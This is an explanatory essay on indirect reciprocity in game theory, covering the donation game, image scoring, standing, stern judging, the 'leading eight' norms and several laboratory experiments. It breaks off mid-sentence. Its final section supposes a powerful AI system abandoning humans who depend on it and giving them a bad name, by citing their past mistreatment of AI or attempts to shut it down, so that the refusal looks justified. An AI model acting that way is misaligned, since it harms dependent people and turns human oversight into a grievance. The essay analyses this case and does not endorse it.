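# Indirect reciprocity and whether helping the weak earns standing with strong agents

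## How a third party can repay help

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which a person who helps someone is later helped by a third party who saw or heard about it. In direct reciprocity, the person who was helped returns the favour, as when a farmer lends his neighbour a plough in spring and the neighbour lends him a horse in autumn. If the neighbour moves away without returning the favour, the farmer may still benefit, because another villager who has heard about the plough may think well of him and lend him a horse. Biologists and economists took up indirect reciprocity because it helps to explain why people give things up for strangers they do not expect to meet again.

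Robert Trivers, who founded the biological theory of reciprocal altruism in 1971, mentioned that someone other than the recipient might return help. The biologist Richard Alexander later coined the term "indirect reciprocity" and built a theory of morality on it. In *Biology of Moral Systems*, Alexander (1987) described indirect reciprocity as developing from direct reciprocity when people watch how others treat each other and use what they see to decide whom to deal with. He thought the return could take three forms. Observers may choose the helper as a partner for profitable exchanges. The group may reward him directly with money, a medal or the rank of a hero. Or his help may strengthen the group, and his descendants and relatives then share in its success.

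Sigmund (2015) points out in *The basis of morality* that researchers now use the term "indirect reciprocity" mostly for the benefits of being seen as a helper, and leave the success of the group aside. They also treat separately the loops in which A helps B, B helps C and C helps A. Such loops need no observer, but Boyd and Richerson found in 1989 that they break easily. The remaining mechanism works through reputation, as people think better of someone who helps and treat him accordingly.

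### The donation game

Theorists study the mechanism in a model called the donation game. Each round pairs two random players from a large population, one as donor and the other as recipient. The donor can either give up an amount c so that the recipient gains a larger amount b, or refuse, in which case neither gains or loses anything. Some or all of the other players learn what happened. New pairs then form, but the population is so large that the same two players almost never meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity.

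Suppose that b is 5 and c is 1. If everybody helps, each player loses 1 on every turn as donor and gains 5 on every turn as recipient, for a net gain of 4 over one turn in each role. If nobody helps, the net gain is 0. But a donor who considers only the current meeting does better by refusing, since she gets 0 instead of −1. She can gain by helping only if refusing would make later donors less willing to help her, which requires them to have some opinion of her. In the simplest versions, this opinion is one of two labels, good or bad.

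The economist Robert Sugden worked out a scheme of this kind in 1986 for what he called the mutual aid game. In the version in *Three essays on indirect reciprocity* (Marietta Leina, 2024), each player is in good or bad standing. Donors help recipients in good standing and refuse the rest. A donor who refuses somebody in good standing falls into bad standing, and regains good standing by helping somebody who has it. Leina shows that purely self-interested players will keep to this scheme if the chance of a further round exceeds 2c/(b + c), where b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the donor. For a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, that threshold is one in three. A donor who helps loses 1 now. In each later round she is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so she expects to gain half of 5 − 1, or 2. When the chance of each further round is one in three, she can expect half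 a round more on average, which is worth 1 and offsets her loss.

### How much donors must know

Sugden's scheme assumes that every donor knows every recipient's standing. That may be nearly true in a village, but it isn't in a city. The best-known result in the field concerns how much of this knowledge donors can lack before the mechanism fails.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, set two types of player against each other. Defectors never help. Discriminators help everyone except those whom they know to have refused on their last turn as donor. A discriminator knows a given recipient's name with probability q, and gives strangers the benefit of the doubt. Nowak and Sigmund proved that discriminators can hold out against defectors only if

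q > c/b.

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, a donor must have more than a one in five chance of knowing the recipient's reputation.

To see why, suppose there is one defector among discriminators. Each time he is the donor, he saves 1 by refusing to help. Each time he is the recipient, the donor knows his reputation with probability q and refuses him, so he expects 5 × (1 − q), while a discriminator gets the full 5. Over one turn in each role, he therefore gains 1 and loses 5q relative to a discriminator. At q = 0.5 he gets 2.5 and a discriminator gets 4. At q = 0.2 both get 4. At q = 0.1 he gets 4.5, and his type spreads because players in the model leave offspring in proportion to what they earn.

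The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A defector starts with a good reputation and keeps it until he first has the chance to help someone, so the game must last long enough for him to lose it and be refused help. Nowak and Sigmund put the required average number of rounds at (bq + c)/(bq − c). When everyone knows everyone's reputation (q = 1), that is 1.5 rounds, which is equivalent to Sugden's one in three chance. The requirement rises to about 2.3 rounds at q = 0.5 and to 9 at q = 0.25, barely above the threshold. Discriminators must also be common enough at the start, because a good reputation brings little help when few donors check reputations. In a long game with q = 0.5, their formula implies that discriminators must make up about two fifths of the population; below that, defectors take over.

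Nowak and Sigmund noted that their condition closely resembles Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping kin when the relatedness of helper and recipient exceeds c/b. Later versions of Nowak and Sigmund's condition refine the left-hand side. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) gives it as γq > c/b, where γ measures how much players care about the future. With γ at 0.9, the threshold for q in our example rises only from 0.20 to about 0.22.

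Nowak and Sigmund also ran simulations in which an average of ten randomly chosen players watched each act. In populations of 20, players whose strategy was to help at least everyone with a clean record made up 90% of the total over the long run. They made up 47% in populations of 50 and only 18% in populations of 100. Ten onlookers are a smaller share of a larger group, so donors in larger groups were less likely to know the recipient's record.

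People behave somewhat like the players in the model. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes an experiment by Wedekind and Milinski with eight groups of ten Swiss students, who played under pseudonyms and knew that direct reciprocity was impossible. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4, and could see all of the recipient's earlier choices. Reviewing this experiment and several like it, Sigmund reports that players known to help others usually improve their own chances of getting help from third parties, and that players' willingness to help often more than doubles when they know others will hear of their decision. In all of these games, though, the students were equals, since each could give and took a turn at giving.

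### Rules for acting and rules for judging

So far, an agent has had a bad reputation if it refused to help at its last opportunity. Observers could assign reputations by many other rules, and most of what follows depends on which rule they use.

Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, distinguishes two rules that a player needs. A donor uses an action rule to decide whether to help, given the reputations involved. One such rule is "Help those with a good reputation, refuse the others." Observers use an assessment rule to decide what reputation the donor now deserves. People who share an action rule can still disagree about assessment. Suppose Ben refused Clara last week, and today Anna refuses Ben. Anna and the observers may agree that one should not help people like Ben, but disagree about whether Anna has kept her good reputation.

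Theorists sort assessment rules by how much an observer considers. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) give the usual definitions in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*. Under a first-order rule, the observer looks only at what the donor did. Under a second-order rule, she also looks at the recipient's reputation, so she can tell a refusal of Ben from a refusal of Clara. Under a third-order rule, she also considers the donor's own earlier reputation. With two possible acts and two possible reputations, there are 4 first-order rules. Including the recipient's reputation gives four situations and 16 rules, and including the donor's as well gives eight situations and 256 rules.

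Most of the argument about whom a donor benefits from helping relies on four rules, none above second order. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares all four. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under each.

| Assessment rule | Helps a recipient with a good name | Refuses a recipient with a good name | Helps a recipient with a bad name | Refuses a recipient with a bad name |
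|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring, the first-order rule that Nowak and Sigmund used, treats helping as always good and refusing as always bad. It is the easiest rule to apply, though *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) calls it evolutionarily unstable. Simple standing descends from Sugden's scheme but differs slightly in how it judges a donor who meets somebody in bad standing. In Marietta Leina's statement of Sugden, the donor keeps whatever standing she had, whereas under simple standing she ends up in good standing whatever she does. Stern judging requires donors to refuse recipients in bad standing, and shunning gives bad standing to any donor who meets one.

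Every rule in the table counts helping a well-regarded person as good and refusing one as bad, so the left half is the same in every row. The rules differ only on recipients with bad names. Under simple standing and stern judging, Anna keeps her good name when she refuses to help Ben, and theorists call such a refusal justified defection. Under image scoring and shunning, the same refusal gives her a bad name.

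Models also differ in whether reputation is public, meaning everyone holds the same opinion of each player, or private, meaning each observer keeps her own. Glynatsi and colleagues assume public reputation, as does much of the mathematical work. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback*, reputation is public because one observer per group watches and then announces the verdict to the rest. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with onlookers, each player kept their own score of every other player.

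The difference matters most under rules that depend on the recipient's reputation, because one disagreement can then lead to another. Suppose Carol thinks well of Ben, David does not, and both apply stern judging. If Anna refuses to help Ben, Carol will think badly of her and David will think well of her, so they now disagree about Anna as well as Ben. Under image scoring, they could not disagree about Anna as long as both saw what she did.

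Sigmund also distinguishes two kinds of ignorance, which models tend to treat separately. Bob may be a stranger to Alice, or she may know him well but have missed his latest act. In Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q covers the first case, and a stranger gets the benefit of the doubt. In other models, an observer who missed the latest act keeps her old opinion.

### Three ways of being weak

In the donation game, everyone who receives help can later give it, but many real recipients have little or no help to give. They can be weak in at least three ways, and a recipient who is weak in one way may not be weak in the others.

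A destitute or gravely ill person may need help constantly and never be able to give any. Marietta Leina observes that most of the literature assumes everyone has the same ability to help. Nowak and Sigmund's analysis is typical in that each player is as likely to be donor as recipient, every donor gives up the same amount, and every recipient gains the same amount. The assumption has a practical purpose, because a player's reputation in these models summarises what he did when it was his turn to give. A player who never has a turn has no record to summarise, and one who has a turn but nothing to give looks exactly like someone who refused.

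No recipient in the donation game can retaliate directly, because the recipient makes no move and will not meet the same donor again. Instead, third parties refuse to help people with bad reputations. Every player eventually becomes a donor, so even someone who was refused help can take part in punishing refusals. Infants and farm animals never become donors, so even if donors treat all of them badly, none can withhold help in return.

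Still others cannot tell anyone how a donor treated them. Models that assume public reputation leave this weakness out, since everyone learns of every act. Nowak and Sigmund's onlooker model is more realistic, but it still always counts the recipient among the witnesses. The effect on incentives can be large. Suppose that three in ten later donors would hear of a refusal, half of them only from the person refused. With a benefit of 5, a donor who refuses saves 1 today but loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in expected help the next time she needs it, so she does better to help. If the recipient cannot speak, only 15 in 100 later donors hear of the refusal, the expected loss falls to 0.75, and she does better to refuse.

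A beggar who has nothing to give can still tell others how he was treated, and a horse that cannot complain to the neighbours can still kick. A newborn cannot give anything, fight back, or tell others. Alexander quotes a 1984 discussion of newborn patients by Strong. One prudent reason for making doctors put their patients first, even patients who cannot judge for themselves, is that any of us might one day be such a patient. Strong observed that this reason fails for newborns, because none of us will be one again.

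### The question

Whether a helper still gets a return when the recipient is weak in these ways depends on her credit for helping, which is how much better her reputation is than it would have been had she refused the same recipient. Her reputation alone is not a good measure, because people may think well of her for other reasons. If the credit is large, she can expect a return from observers, but if it is zero, help for the weak has to rest on something other than reputation.

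Alexander thought that people in large societies gain by small acts of help "to whomever may be needy", because an audience uses such acts to pick out good partners and because people who withhold small kindnesses are judged harshly. He also held that the standing a person lost through marked selfishness would almost certainly outweigh what he gained by it, but only "in the absence of overriding power differentials". That exception matters because, in the donation game, a third party has her own reason to repay a helper, since she will need help later and wants to keep a good reputation. An observer so strong that he will never need anyone's help lacks that reason, so if he rewards those who were kind to the weak, he must have a different reason.

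There are five competing views of what happens in such cases. The first is that observers reward the act of helping itself, whoever receives the help. The second is that credit depends on the recipient's reputation, so helping the weak earns credit only if observers think well of them, and may even harm the helper if they do not. The third is that help shows what the helper is like. This view starts from partner choice, which Roberts (2015) built into a model of indirect reciprocity in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. Its supporters argue that observers looking for a partner learn most from help that the recipient could never have repaid. The fourth is that reputation matters only among parties who can repay one another, and how they treat outsiders hardly affects it. The fifth is that powerful observers will reward mercy, so agents much stronger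 than those they judge, possibly including future AI systems, will treat others according to how those others treated the weak.

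## The view that any help earns credit

Observers who apply image scoring judge a donor only by whether she helped. If they see Anna feed a hungry newborn, she gets a good name, and if they see her leave it unfed, she gets a bad one. The newborn's weakness does not affect her credit, which would be the same if she had helped a rich neighbour with a long memory.

The evolutionary biologist Manfred Milinski holds a broad version of this view. In *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, he compares reputation to money. People earn it through any costly investment in others and can spend it when they need help from someone who knows their name. He describes experiments in which the help went to people who would never return it. In one, students paid much more into a pool for a newspaper advertisement about protecting the climate when the other players could see their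 payments, and the others rewarded those who had paid in a helping game played in alternate rounds. In another, donors were equally willing to reward a recipient for having paid into a common pool whether or not the donors had a share in it. People also rewarded gifts to the children's charity UNICEF.

Image scoring also protects the weak by removing one motive to slander them. Under simple standing or stern judging, a donor who doesn't want to help a beggar can refuse him and keep her reputation by convincing others that he is a cheat. Under image scoring, refusing him hurts her reputation whatever others think of him.

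### How one mistake spreads

Cooperation under image scoring depends on donors refusing to help people with bad reputations, since otherwise defectors lose nothing. But a donor who refuses anyone damages her own reputation, a conflict that Roberts calls the rule's Achilles heel.

Suppose that help is worth 5 to the recipient and takes 1 from the donor, the usual values, and that Anna meets Ben, who has never helped anybody. If she refuses to help him, she saves 1 but loses 5 the next time she needs help from a donor who knows she refused. She therefore does better by helping him, as does everyone else who meets him, so Ben has no reason to start helping.

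If nobody ever makes a mistake, this problem can go unnoticed in a population of discriminators. Everyone has a good name, so discriminators help everyone and earn exactly what unconditional helpers earn. Their payoffs differ only when some intended help fails to arrive. Suppose again that everyone is a discriminator with a good name, and that a player's name depends only on her last act as donor.

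1. Anna means to help Ben, but her money goes astray. Observers see a refusal, and Anna gets a bad name.
2. Carol meets Anna and refuses her, as the action rule requires. Anna loses 5, and Carol gets a bad name.
3. David meets Carol and refuses her. Carol loses 5, and David gets a bad name for the next donor to act on.

Nobody in this chain is a defector. Anna can recover her good name by helping somebody who has one, but by then her bad name has already passed to Carol. On average, each player with a bad name causes one donor to refuse in each round, and that donor gets a bad name in turn. The number of bad names would therefore stay the same without mistakes, and each new mistake raises it. Berger and Grüne (2014), in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, calculate that if a share p of donors helped last time and each intended act of help fails with probability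 α, only (1 − α)p will help next time. When 5% of intended help fails, fewer than half of donors still help after 14 rounds. The rate keeps falling towards zero, and a lower error rate only slows the fall.

Players also have a reason to abandon the strategy before that happens. Suppose mistakes have left one player in ten with a bad name, and everyone knows everyone's record. A discriminator refuses one recipient in ten. She saves 0.1 per turn as donor but loses 0.5 per turn as recipient, because others then refuse her. An unconditional helper gives up the 0.1 but keeps the 0.5, so unconditional helpers spread. A defector saves 1 by refusing and loses 5 times the share of discriminators among donors. Once fewer than one donor in five discriminates, defectors earn more than unconditional helpers and spread.

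Panchanathan and Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* (2003) that when players make errors, indirect reciprocity can be based on standing but not on image scoring. Leimar and Hammerstein had already argued for standing in 2001, using a model with a more complex population structure. Under simple standing, Carol stays in good standing when she refuses to help Anna. David therefore helps Carol, and one player loses one benefit because of the mistake.

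This remedy leaves people with bad names worse off. Carol now has a good name whether she helps Anna or refuses her, so she earns no credit for helping. Under image scoring, observers consider only the act, so they give the same credit for feeding a newborn as for feeding a swindler. This makes image scoring attractive as a protection for the weak, but it also makes it unstable.

### What people do in the laboratory

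The theory favoured standing, but people might still judge by image scoring. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested the two against each other in 23 groups, each with six ordinary subjects and a seventh player whom they had secretly told never to help. Under either rule, people would refuse to help this player, but image scorers would mark down donors who had refused him, while people who judge by standing would excuse them.

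Over 16 rounds, the other players refused these donors almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they made up for refusing the seventh player by refusing others less often, which would have been pointless if they had expected to be excused. In 12 of the groups, players could see whom a recipient had refused as well as how often. This made no obvious difference, and Milinski thinks that is probably because everyone had watched every earlier interaction anyway. On this evidence, a donor gets some credit for helping even a known shirker, which suggests she would also get credit for helping someone who is blameless but unable to give.

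Marietta Leina objects that the 2001 test misrepresented standing by making players piece it together from long records of who had refused whom. Under Sugden's scheme, each person has one label that summarises their past, and a donor needs to know only that label. Leina and Milinski also disagree about a 2005 experiment by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels. Milinski considers its result similar to his own, while Leina cites it as evidence that information about whom a player refused can significantly affect cooperation.

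Marietta Leina therefore ran an experiment in which a computer worked out the labels for 144 students in 24 groups of six. Half the groups used image scoring and half used standing. In each round, a donor could pay £4 to give the recipient £10. Under image scoring, a player's score was the number of times she had helped in her last five turns as donor, from 0 to 5. Under standing, it was 0 or 1, and the rule followed Leimar and Hammerstein's version, in which a player in bad standing can regain good standing by helping anybody. Each group also played a version in which help cost half the players £2 and the other half £6.

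| | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate of helping, equal costs | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Average rate of helping, unequal costs | 66.8% | 47.0% |
| Help to recipients with the lowest score, equal costs | 58.5% | 11.5% |
| Help to recipients with the highest score, equal costs | 79.1% | 59.2% |
| Help to recipients with the lowest score, unequal costs | 36.5% | 12.2% |
| Help to recipients with the highest score, unequal costs | 78.1% | 64.3% |

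Donors helped more under image scoring, and far more when recipients had the worst records. But those who helped got little back. When helping cost all players the same, a player who always refused could expect £6.09 per turn as recipient, and one who always helped could expect £7.20. Always helping therefore cost £4 per turn as donor and brought in only £1.11 more per turn as recipient. The figure for refusers rests on only about 40 decisions, so it may be off by a good deal. Under standing, a good name was slightly more profitable than a bad one, with a net gain of £1.82 against £1.15. Image scoring did reward players whose help cost only £2, and they did best by helping four times in five.

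So profit was not the main reason players helped under image scoring. Engelmann and Fischbacher, whose design Marietta Leina adapted, had compared public scores with scores that donors could not see. They attributed about half of the help under public scores to players building a reputation, and half to a preference for rewarding people who had helped. Some players may also have misjudged what a high score would earn them. The experiment cannot show which rule people would apply on their own, because the computer assigned the scores.

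The length of the record also seems to matter. In a further experiment with 216 participants, Marietta Leina reduced the image score to a single label based only on the player's last act, the version under which cooperation breaks down in theory. This time, players helped more under Sugden's original standing rule than under the shortened image score, and their cooperation was more stable.

### Longer records and private opinions

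In the chain of mistakes that began with Anna, each donor judged the next person by a single act. Milinski points out that somebody who has helped fifteen more times than she has refused keeps a good score even if she refuses once more or an observer misses a few of her acts. Standing is more easily misjudged when information is missing. To know whether Carol's refusal of Anna was justified, an observer has to know Anna's standing at the time, which depends on whom Anna had refused and why, and so on. Missing one of these earlier refusals can leave the observer unable to judge. He suspects that this is why people use the cruder rule of scoring.

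Berger and Grüne turned this idea into a model. Before deciding, each donor sees a random sample of the recipient's past acts and helps if it contains no more than a set number of refusals. If donors see five acts and overlook up to two refusals, Carol helps Anna despite Anna's one failure, and the chain of refusals stops. Berger and Grüne proved that with samples of two or more acts, a population of such tolerant discriminators can resist both defectors and unconditional helpers, even though some attempts to help fail.

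Donors must not be so tolerant that refusing has no consequences. In their model, a population is stable when a player who refuses slightly more often loses about as much in help as she saves by refusing. With a benefit of 5, a cost of 1, samples of five and a limit of two refusals, this happens when just under 9% of intended help fails. If only 5% fails, donors almost never see three refusals in a sample, and a player who refuses slightly more often loses only about a third of what she saves. Stricter players then do better, and the population is no longer stable. Berger and Grüne acknowledge that when errors are rare, the range of costs at which a given limit is stable can be extremely narrow. Their result disproves the claim that image scoring must fail, but whether image scoring works in a particular society depends on how well people's tolerance matches their error rate.

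The model also works with private reputations. Each donor draws her own sample, so two donors may think differently of Anna, and neither needs to hear the other's opinion. Most models of standing and similar rules assume that people build and spread reputations truthfully and at no cost. Berger and Grüne cite Suzuki and Kimura (2013), who found that cooperation becomes impossible in such models if building and spreading reputations costs people even a little. Image scoring still requires observers to know who did what. Nax, Perc and colleagues (2015), in *Stability of cooperation under image scoring in group interactions*, note that in many real situations people learn only how a group behaved, so they cannot credit the member who helped.

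### What the view leaves unexplained

Even if image scoring is stable, it gives no extra credit for helping the weak. Anna gets the same credit for lending a coat to a freezing child as for lending one to a millionaire, provided that she gives up as much in each case. Image scoring does not explain why people might think better of her for helping the child. Nor does it explain why anyone would think worse of a man who kicks a beggar than of one who walks past, since the donation game treats both as failing to help.

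Image scoring also hurts the reputations of some of the weak. A newborn has never had a turn as donor, so others give it the benefit of the doubt. A beggar who has had many turns and nothing to give is worse off, because Berger and Grüne count a donor who lacks the means to help as having refused. However tolerant the discriminators are, his count of refusals soon exceeds their limit, and they refuse him. An observer who applies image scoring then lowers their scores for refusing him.

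## The view that credit depends on the recipient's name

Under image scoring, an observer thinks worse of Anna for refusing a beggar, whoever the beggar is. On a rival view, the observer should first consider the beggar's own reputation. Anna does wrong to refuse a beggar with a good reputation, but not one with a reputation for cheating, and under some rules she would do wrong by helping the second. On this view, helping a weak person earns credit only to the extent that observers think well of him.

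The argument for this view starts from a flaw in image scoring, which damages donors' reputations when they refuse to help people with bad reputations.

### Good standing

Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, says he based his model on a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When sickness or injury kept a man from work, his workmates took up a collection for him. In the model, one randomly chosen worker falls sick in each period and the others decide whether to contribute. Workers lose and regain good standing in the same way as donors do in the donation game.

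The custom requires nothing for a sick worker in bad standing, so his workmates can give him nothing without losing their own standing. Milinski remarks in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* that this seems fair, and Sugden's account of moral feeling suggests why. Once everybody follows a custom, people come to expect it of each other. If someone deliberately harms another person by frustrating that expectation, the victim resents it and bystanders sympathize with the victim. On this account, a worker who gave nothing last month can't reasonably expect a collection this month, so few people will feel resentment on his behalf if there isn't one.

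The same idea fixes a problem with tit for tat, the strategy of copying a partner's last move. If one of two such players defects, they keep retaliating for each other's latest retaliation. *Co-operation and limited rationality*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, describes Sugden's solution, in which the player who defected first accepts the retaliation as justified and cooperates anyway, ending the cycle.

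Leimar and Hammerstein's version lets a donor recover her standing by helping anyone, not only someone in good standing. Marietta Leina shows how much this can matter by supposing that everyone starts in bad standing. Nobody ever helps again under Sugden's rule, because there is no one in good standing to help, whereas under Leimar and Hammerstein's every donor helps at the first opportunity and the population recovers.

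### The leading eight

The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa tested all 256 assessment rules up to third order, pairing each with all 16 action rules that a donor could follow given her own name and the recipient's. In eight of these 4,096 combinations, nearly everybody helps when mistakes are rare and nobody gains by switching to a different action rule. Theorists call these combinations the leading eight.

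Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, summarize what the eight norms have in common in four principles. Donors with good names help recipients with good names, and keep their own good names by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a recipient with a good name gets a bad one. Donors with good names refuse to help recipients with bad names, and keep their good names when they do. Donors with bad names can regain good ones by helping recipients with good names.

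The eight differ only in how observers judge certain dealings with recipients who have bad names. The table shows a donor's credit for helping such a recipient. The credit is +1 if helping gives her a good name and refusing gives her a bad one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 if her name is the same either way.

| Rule | Credit if the donor has a good name | Credit if the donor has a bad name |
|---|---|---|
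| L1, standing | 0 | +1 |
| L2, consistent standing | −1 | +1 |
| L3, simple standing | 0 | 0 |
| L4 | 0 | −1 |
| L5 | −1 | 0 |
| L6, stern judging | −1 | −1 |
| L7, staying | 0 | 0 |
| L8, judging | −1 | 0 |

Leimar and Hammerstein's version of good standing is L1, and Sugden's original is L7. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, named L7 "staying" because the donor's name stays as it was when observers abstain from judging. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight.

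None of the eight norms gives a donor with a good name credit for helping someone with a bad one, and under four of them she loses her good name for it. Only donors with bad names can gain by such help, and only under L1 and L2. So if the weak have bad names, the people with the most reason to help them are others with bad names.

### Why a stable rule cannot reward such help

This pattern follows from a general condition. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a donor does better to help when

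credit for helping × value of a good name > c,

where credit is the chance of a good name after helping minus the chance after refusing, and c is the cost of the help. When observers judge by the act and the recipient's name alone, and donors help only people with good names, a good name is worth exactly b, the benefit of being helped once. The reason is that a player's name lasts only until her next turn as donor, when observers replace it. She is as likely to be recipient as donor in each round, so on average she has one turn as recipient before that happens. With a good name she gets help on that turn, and with a bad one she does not.

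In the running example a good name is worth 5 and helping costs 1. Anna's credit for helping Carol, who has a good name, is 1, so she helps, because 1 × 5 exceeds 1. Ben has a bad name. If the credit for helping him were above one fifth, Anna and every other donor would gain by helping him too, and he would lose nothing by having a bad name, as happens under image scoring. So a rule of this kind can sustain cooperation only if the credit for helping people with bad names stays below c/b, which is one fifth here.

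When observers give each act a definite verdict, credit must be +1, 0 or −1, so the ceiling leaves only 0 and −1. Murase and Hilbe checked this case in full. They found sixteen stable rules beyond the leading eight that produce full cooperation, though the sixteen need a benefit more than twice the cost. Under all twenty-four, a donor with a good name keeps it when she refuses a recipient with a bad one.

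This is the strongest theoretical argument for the view, because it shows that observers who reward people for helping defectors destroy the incentive to cooperate. But the proof assumes that everyone has the same opinion of each player and that a name is a single label. Neither assumption holds for Berger and Grüne's tolerant discriminators, who draw their own samples from a longer record, so the proof does not apply to them.

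### Stern judging

Under simple standing and L7, Anna can give up some of her own payoff to help Ben and keep her good name, but under stern judging she loses it if she helps him. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) gave the rule its name in *Stern-Judging*, after it won a contest among all the rules they allowed.

Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 people, each tribe with one assessment rule drawn from the 256. Within a tribe, everybody played the donation game once with everybody else, and people then tended to copy the strategies of those who had earned most. Occasionally two tribes came into conflict, and the loser's rule shifted towards the winner's. Each run lasted 9,000 generations before they recorded the rules in force over the next 1,000, and they did 500 runs for each size of benefit. The same rule emerged however they modelled the conflicts. It was also simpler than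 it had to be, because it did not depend on the donor's own past, which observers could have taken into account.

Pacheco and colleagues attribute stern judging's success to its lack of ambiguity. Under this rule, one act in every encounter earns a good reputation and the other earns a bad one. Under simple standing and shunning, this isn't true when the recipient has a bad reputation. Stern judging also lets a single right act restore even the worst reputation and a single wrong one destroy even the best, which they call "prompt forgiving" and "implacable punishment."

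The penalty for helping Ben also discourages indiscriminate generosity, which defectors depend on. Under simple standing, a donor who helps him loses 1, while under stern judging she also loses a good name worth 5.

These results depend on nearly perfect information. In the simulations, one witness judged each act with an error rate of one in a thousand, and his verdict reached the whole tribe without distortion. Stern judging can tolerate more error as long as reputations are public. Under Glynatsi and colleagues' formula, if a tenth of intended help fails, observers mistake a tenth of refusals for help, and a tenth of verdicts are reversed, the rule remains stable when the benefit of help is just over one and a half times its cost. It does much worse when reputations are private and disagreements can spread.

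### What helping the weak earns

Suppose observers think well of a weak recipient with probability g, and the donor must decide whether to help without knowing whether they do. Her expected credit for helping is g times her credit for helping someone with a good name, plus (1 − g) times her credit for helping someone with a bad one. Under stern judging, that is g × 1 + (1 − g) × (−1), or 2g − 1.

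| Assessment rule | Recipient has a good name | Recipient has a bad name | Good name with probability g | g = 0.3 | g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Simple standing | +1 | 0 | g | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Shunning | +1 | 0 | g | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Stern judging | +1 | −1 | 2g − 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

Multiplying by 5 and subtracting the cost of 1 gives the donor's expected gain from helping. At g = 0.8 she gains 4 under image scoring, 3 under simple standing or shunning and 2 under stern judging, so the choice of rule hardly matters to her decision. At g = 0.3 she gains 4 under image scoring and 0.5 under simple standing or shunning, but loses 3 under stern judging. She gains by helping if g exceeds 0.2 under simple standing, or 0.6 under stern judging.

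Simple standing and shunning give equal credit, but a donor under shunning has an additional reason to avoid the weak. If she meets someone with a bad name, she loses her own good name whether or not she helps, so she does best to avoid people who ask for help.

The answer therefore depends on g. People who cannot give may struggle to earn a good name, and under the four principles they cannot recover a lost one, because recovery always requires helping someone.

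### Whether people excuse the refusal

All of the leading eight depend on justified defection. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, asked whether ordinary people also excuse a donor who refuses someone with a bad name. They ran three experiments, each with a different set of 200 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing service.

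In one scenario, participants imagined working in a restaurant where Alice asks Bob to take over her night shift. Alice was described either as hard-working and always willing to cover for others, or as someone who often skips shifts for selfish reasons and is disliked by her colleagues. In another, Alice asks a neighbour for personal advice, and the bad Alice gossips and forces her opinions on people. The last scenario was a simple giving game between Player A and Player B, in which B had donated either five times out of five or never. Participants judged the donor in all four combinations of helping or refusing a good or a bad recipient. They rated how reliable he was, how much they liked him and how sympathetic they felt to him, each from 1 to 5, for a total between 3 and 15 with a midpoint of 9. The table gives the median totals and the differences between them.

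| | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Credit for helping a good recipient | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Credit for helping a bad recipient | 3 | 3 | 2 |

People rated refusing to help a bad recipient exactly at the midpoint each time. If the raters had been a mixture of image scorers, who condemn the refusal, and followers of simple standing, who approve of it, the ratings would have had two peaks. Yamamoto and colleagues found one peak in the middle and concluded that people withhold judgement.

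Stern judging fits these data worst. Under it, Bob should lose his good reputation by covering for a selfish colleague, but participants rated him almost as highly as if he had covered for a good one. L1 fits better, if a neutral rating means that Bob's reputation stays as it was. Under L1, helping always earns a good reputation, and refusing to help a bad recipient leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. Yamamoto and colleagues make the same comparison, but they gave Bob no past reputation, so they could not test whether he would have kept it.

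Helping a bad recipient earns about three sevenths as much credit as helping a good one in the two everyday stories, and two thirds as much in the game. Both are well above the one fifth of full credit that a stable rule could allow in the running example. A population of such judges would go on helping people like Ben, which is good for the weak but, by the theorists' argument, bad for cooperation. The comparison is rough, since a rating out of 15 is not a probability of getting help.

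The experiments are also limited because participants had nothing at stake and did not decide whether to help Bob later. The bad versions of Alice were irritating but had done nobody serious harm, so people might be more willing to excuse Bob for refusing to help a thief. Yamamoto and colleagues also point out that a middle rating could mean "I don't know" as easily as "I would rather not judge". Still, the findings agree with the 2001 experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which players who had refused to help a known shirker got little sympathy for it.

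### A bad name as a pretext

Justified defection sustains cooperation only if the people with bad names deserve them. A donor who doesn't want to help can try to give the recipient a bad name so that refusing him counts as justified.

A powerful AI system might have such a motive. Suppose several AI systems, each far stronger than any human group, need one another's trust, and one of them would save resources by abandoning people who depend on it. Under any of the leading eight, it would lose its good name by doing so if the others thought well of those people, but not if humans had a bad name. It could try to give humans a bad name by pointing to their past mistreatment of AI systems or their attempts to shut such systems down. Under stern judging, even AI systems that had no wish to abandon anyone would then have a reason to stop helping, since they would lose their own good names if they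 continued.

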